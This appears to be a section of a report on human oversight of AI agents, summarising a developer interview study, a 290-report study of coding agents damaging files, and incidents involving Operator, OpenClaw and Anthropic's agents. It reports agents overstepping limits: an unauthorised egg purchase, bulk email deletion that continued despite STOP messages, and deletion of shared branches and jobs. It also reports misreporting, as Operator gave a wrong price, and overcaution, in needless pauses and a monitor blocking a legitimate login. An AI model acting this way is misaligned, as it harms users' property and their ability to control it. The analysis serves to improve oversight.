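For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished them quickly.

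To save time when reviewing, they checked the agent's plan instead of its work, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know. The habit of checking the plan instead of the work may help explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans and so few individual actions. This habit is efficient if the agent follows the plan, but an agent can depart from a good plan at any step.

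In the 2026 survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. This may be consistent with the earlier interviews, because tasks had become longer since then and people can stop an agent occasionally without watching it closely.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports about coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. ("YOLO mode" means running an agent with all permission requests switched off.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 come from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults.

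Zhong and colleagues sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work. They grouped the causes by the model, the program around it and the user's review:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
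| **Model** | **168** |
| Took an action that did not match what the user wanted | 130 |
| Ignored or lost an instruction | 56 |
| Followed an attacker's hidden instruction | 21 |
| **Surrounding program** | **218** |
| Protection failed or did not fit the task | 147 |
| Fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| **User's review** | **105** |
| Automatic approval | 80 |
| Request did not explain the effect | 31 |

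The numbers overlap because one report can have several causes. For example, six reports involved both automatic approval and an uninformative request.

In the 80 cases of automatic approval, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. But even a careful user could have approved the 31 uninformative requests. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user cannot tell from the file name what the program will do. Paying more attention would help only if the user opened the file and understood it.

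Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, so users could not rely on it to alert them.

These numbers cannot show how often agents damage files, because public reports leave out the sessions without damage. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than a lost draft, and they cannot report damage they haven't noticed. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but this may only mean that Claude Code had more users or that its users were more likely to report problems.

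Comparing the reports with usage data would also be misleading. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with approval requests switched off. But the reports cover 13 products over two years and include weaknesses that harmed nobody, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that switching requests off adds little risk.

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and asks in advance only about sensitive access such as reading a password file. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked the user less often. The approach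 works for files because a program can keep two versions of them, but it cannot hold back an email that the agent sends through a website.

### Critical actions without a request

Individual cases show how an agent comes to skip a request but not how often this happens, because news outlets don't report the checkouts where the agent stops as intended.

#### Operator buys eggs

For The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a journalist asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. The journalist supplied an address and logged Operator in to grocery delivery services that had credit cards saved. Operator found eggs for $5.99, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. The journalist walked away from the computer.

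A few minutes later, the journalist's credit card app showed a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the price as $19.68.

OpenAI's policy required Operator to ask before any purchase. The company said Operator had made a mistake, and that it was investigating why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and introducing stricter requirements. In OpenAI's own test, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so a miss like this is not surprising.

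Operator bought eggs without permission when the user had only asked it to search for them. A single misunderstanding could explain both mistakes, because an agent that believes the user asked it to buy eggs may also believe that the user has already agreed to pay for them. The formula *r* × *c* leaves out this possibility.

Without the saved card, Operator would have had to stop for the card details, even if it had not recognised the purchase as critical. The card app alerted the journalist only after the payment. If the bank had required approval first, as in the external validation described earlier, the journalist could have refused.

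#### OpenClaw deletes a researcher's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent advertised on its website as clearing the user's inbox. Yue told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until told to, according to Yue's posts, which the blogger Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

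Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. During compaction, the agent lost the instruction to wait, and it then started deleting old emails in bulk. Yue sent several messages from a phone over about three minutes, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it there.

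The instruction was a requested pause, so it worked only while the agent could still read it. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an agent lost an instruction in a similar way. They point out that a better model alone cannot solve this, because no model can follow an instruction it no longer has. A program that blocked every deletion until Yue approved it would not have depended on the agent's memory.

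OpenClaw had some protection. Tom's Hardware describes a memory file whose contents survive compaction. It also reports readers' comments that "stop" on its own is a built-in command, though all of Yue's messages contained other words. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". But a user in a hurry should not have to remember the exact wording of an emergency command.

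Ahmed quotes a speaker at a technology conference who exaggerated the incident, saying that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The commands in Yue's screenshot targeted older emails that were not on a list to keep.

#### Vague instructions in Anthropic's own work

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agents. In one example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of some code). The agent issued a command to delete the copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the tasks running on a shared system and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else.

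As with the eggs, the agent had an instruction that seemed to cover the action. OpenAI's workplace tests deliberately used ambiguous instructions, and these examples suggest that agents face similar ambiguity in everyday use.

### Complaints about needless requests

The journalist who received the eggs also complained that Operator paused too often to ask for help, and called this one of its biggest limitations. Many of those pauses were for information it lacked, such as a password. Operator could therefore seem too cautious and still make a purchase without asking, because it stopped more reliably when it was stuck than when it could continue.

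The journalist also caught a mistake that Operator had not pointed out in any of its requests. Operator reported an internet plan for $13 a month, which seemed too cheap, so the journalist looked at the browser window. The page showed "-$13", meaning the plan cost $13 less than the current one.

Software practitioners also complain about frequent requests. One told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. If Auto-review judged correctly in OpenAI's breakdown, 713 of the 720 requests would have been unnecessary. But removing most requests would not meet the needs of the 22% of survey respondents who refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time, or of the 56% who want finer control over what an agent may do.

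Fixed rules can cause trouble when they block an action without the user being consulted. A reviewer for the newsletter Understanding AI had OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent shop for groceries at Harris Teeter, a supermarket chain. The login page was on the website of Kroger, which owns the chain, and a safety monitor blocked it as irrelevant to the conversation. The agent gave up after six minutes. The user could have resolved this with one click if the agent had asked whether Kroger's site was the right place to log in.
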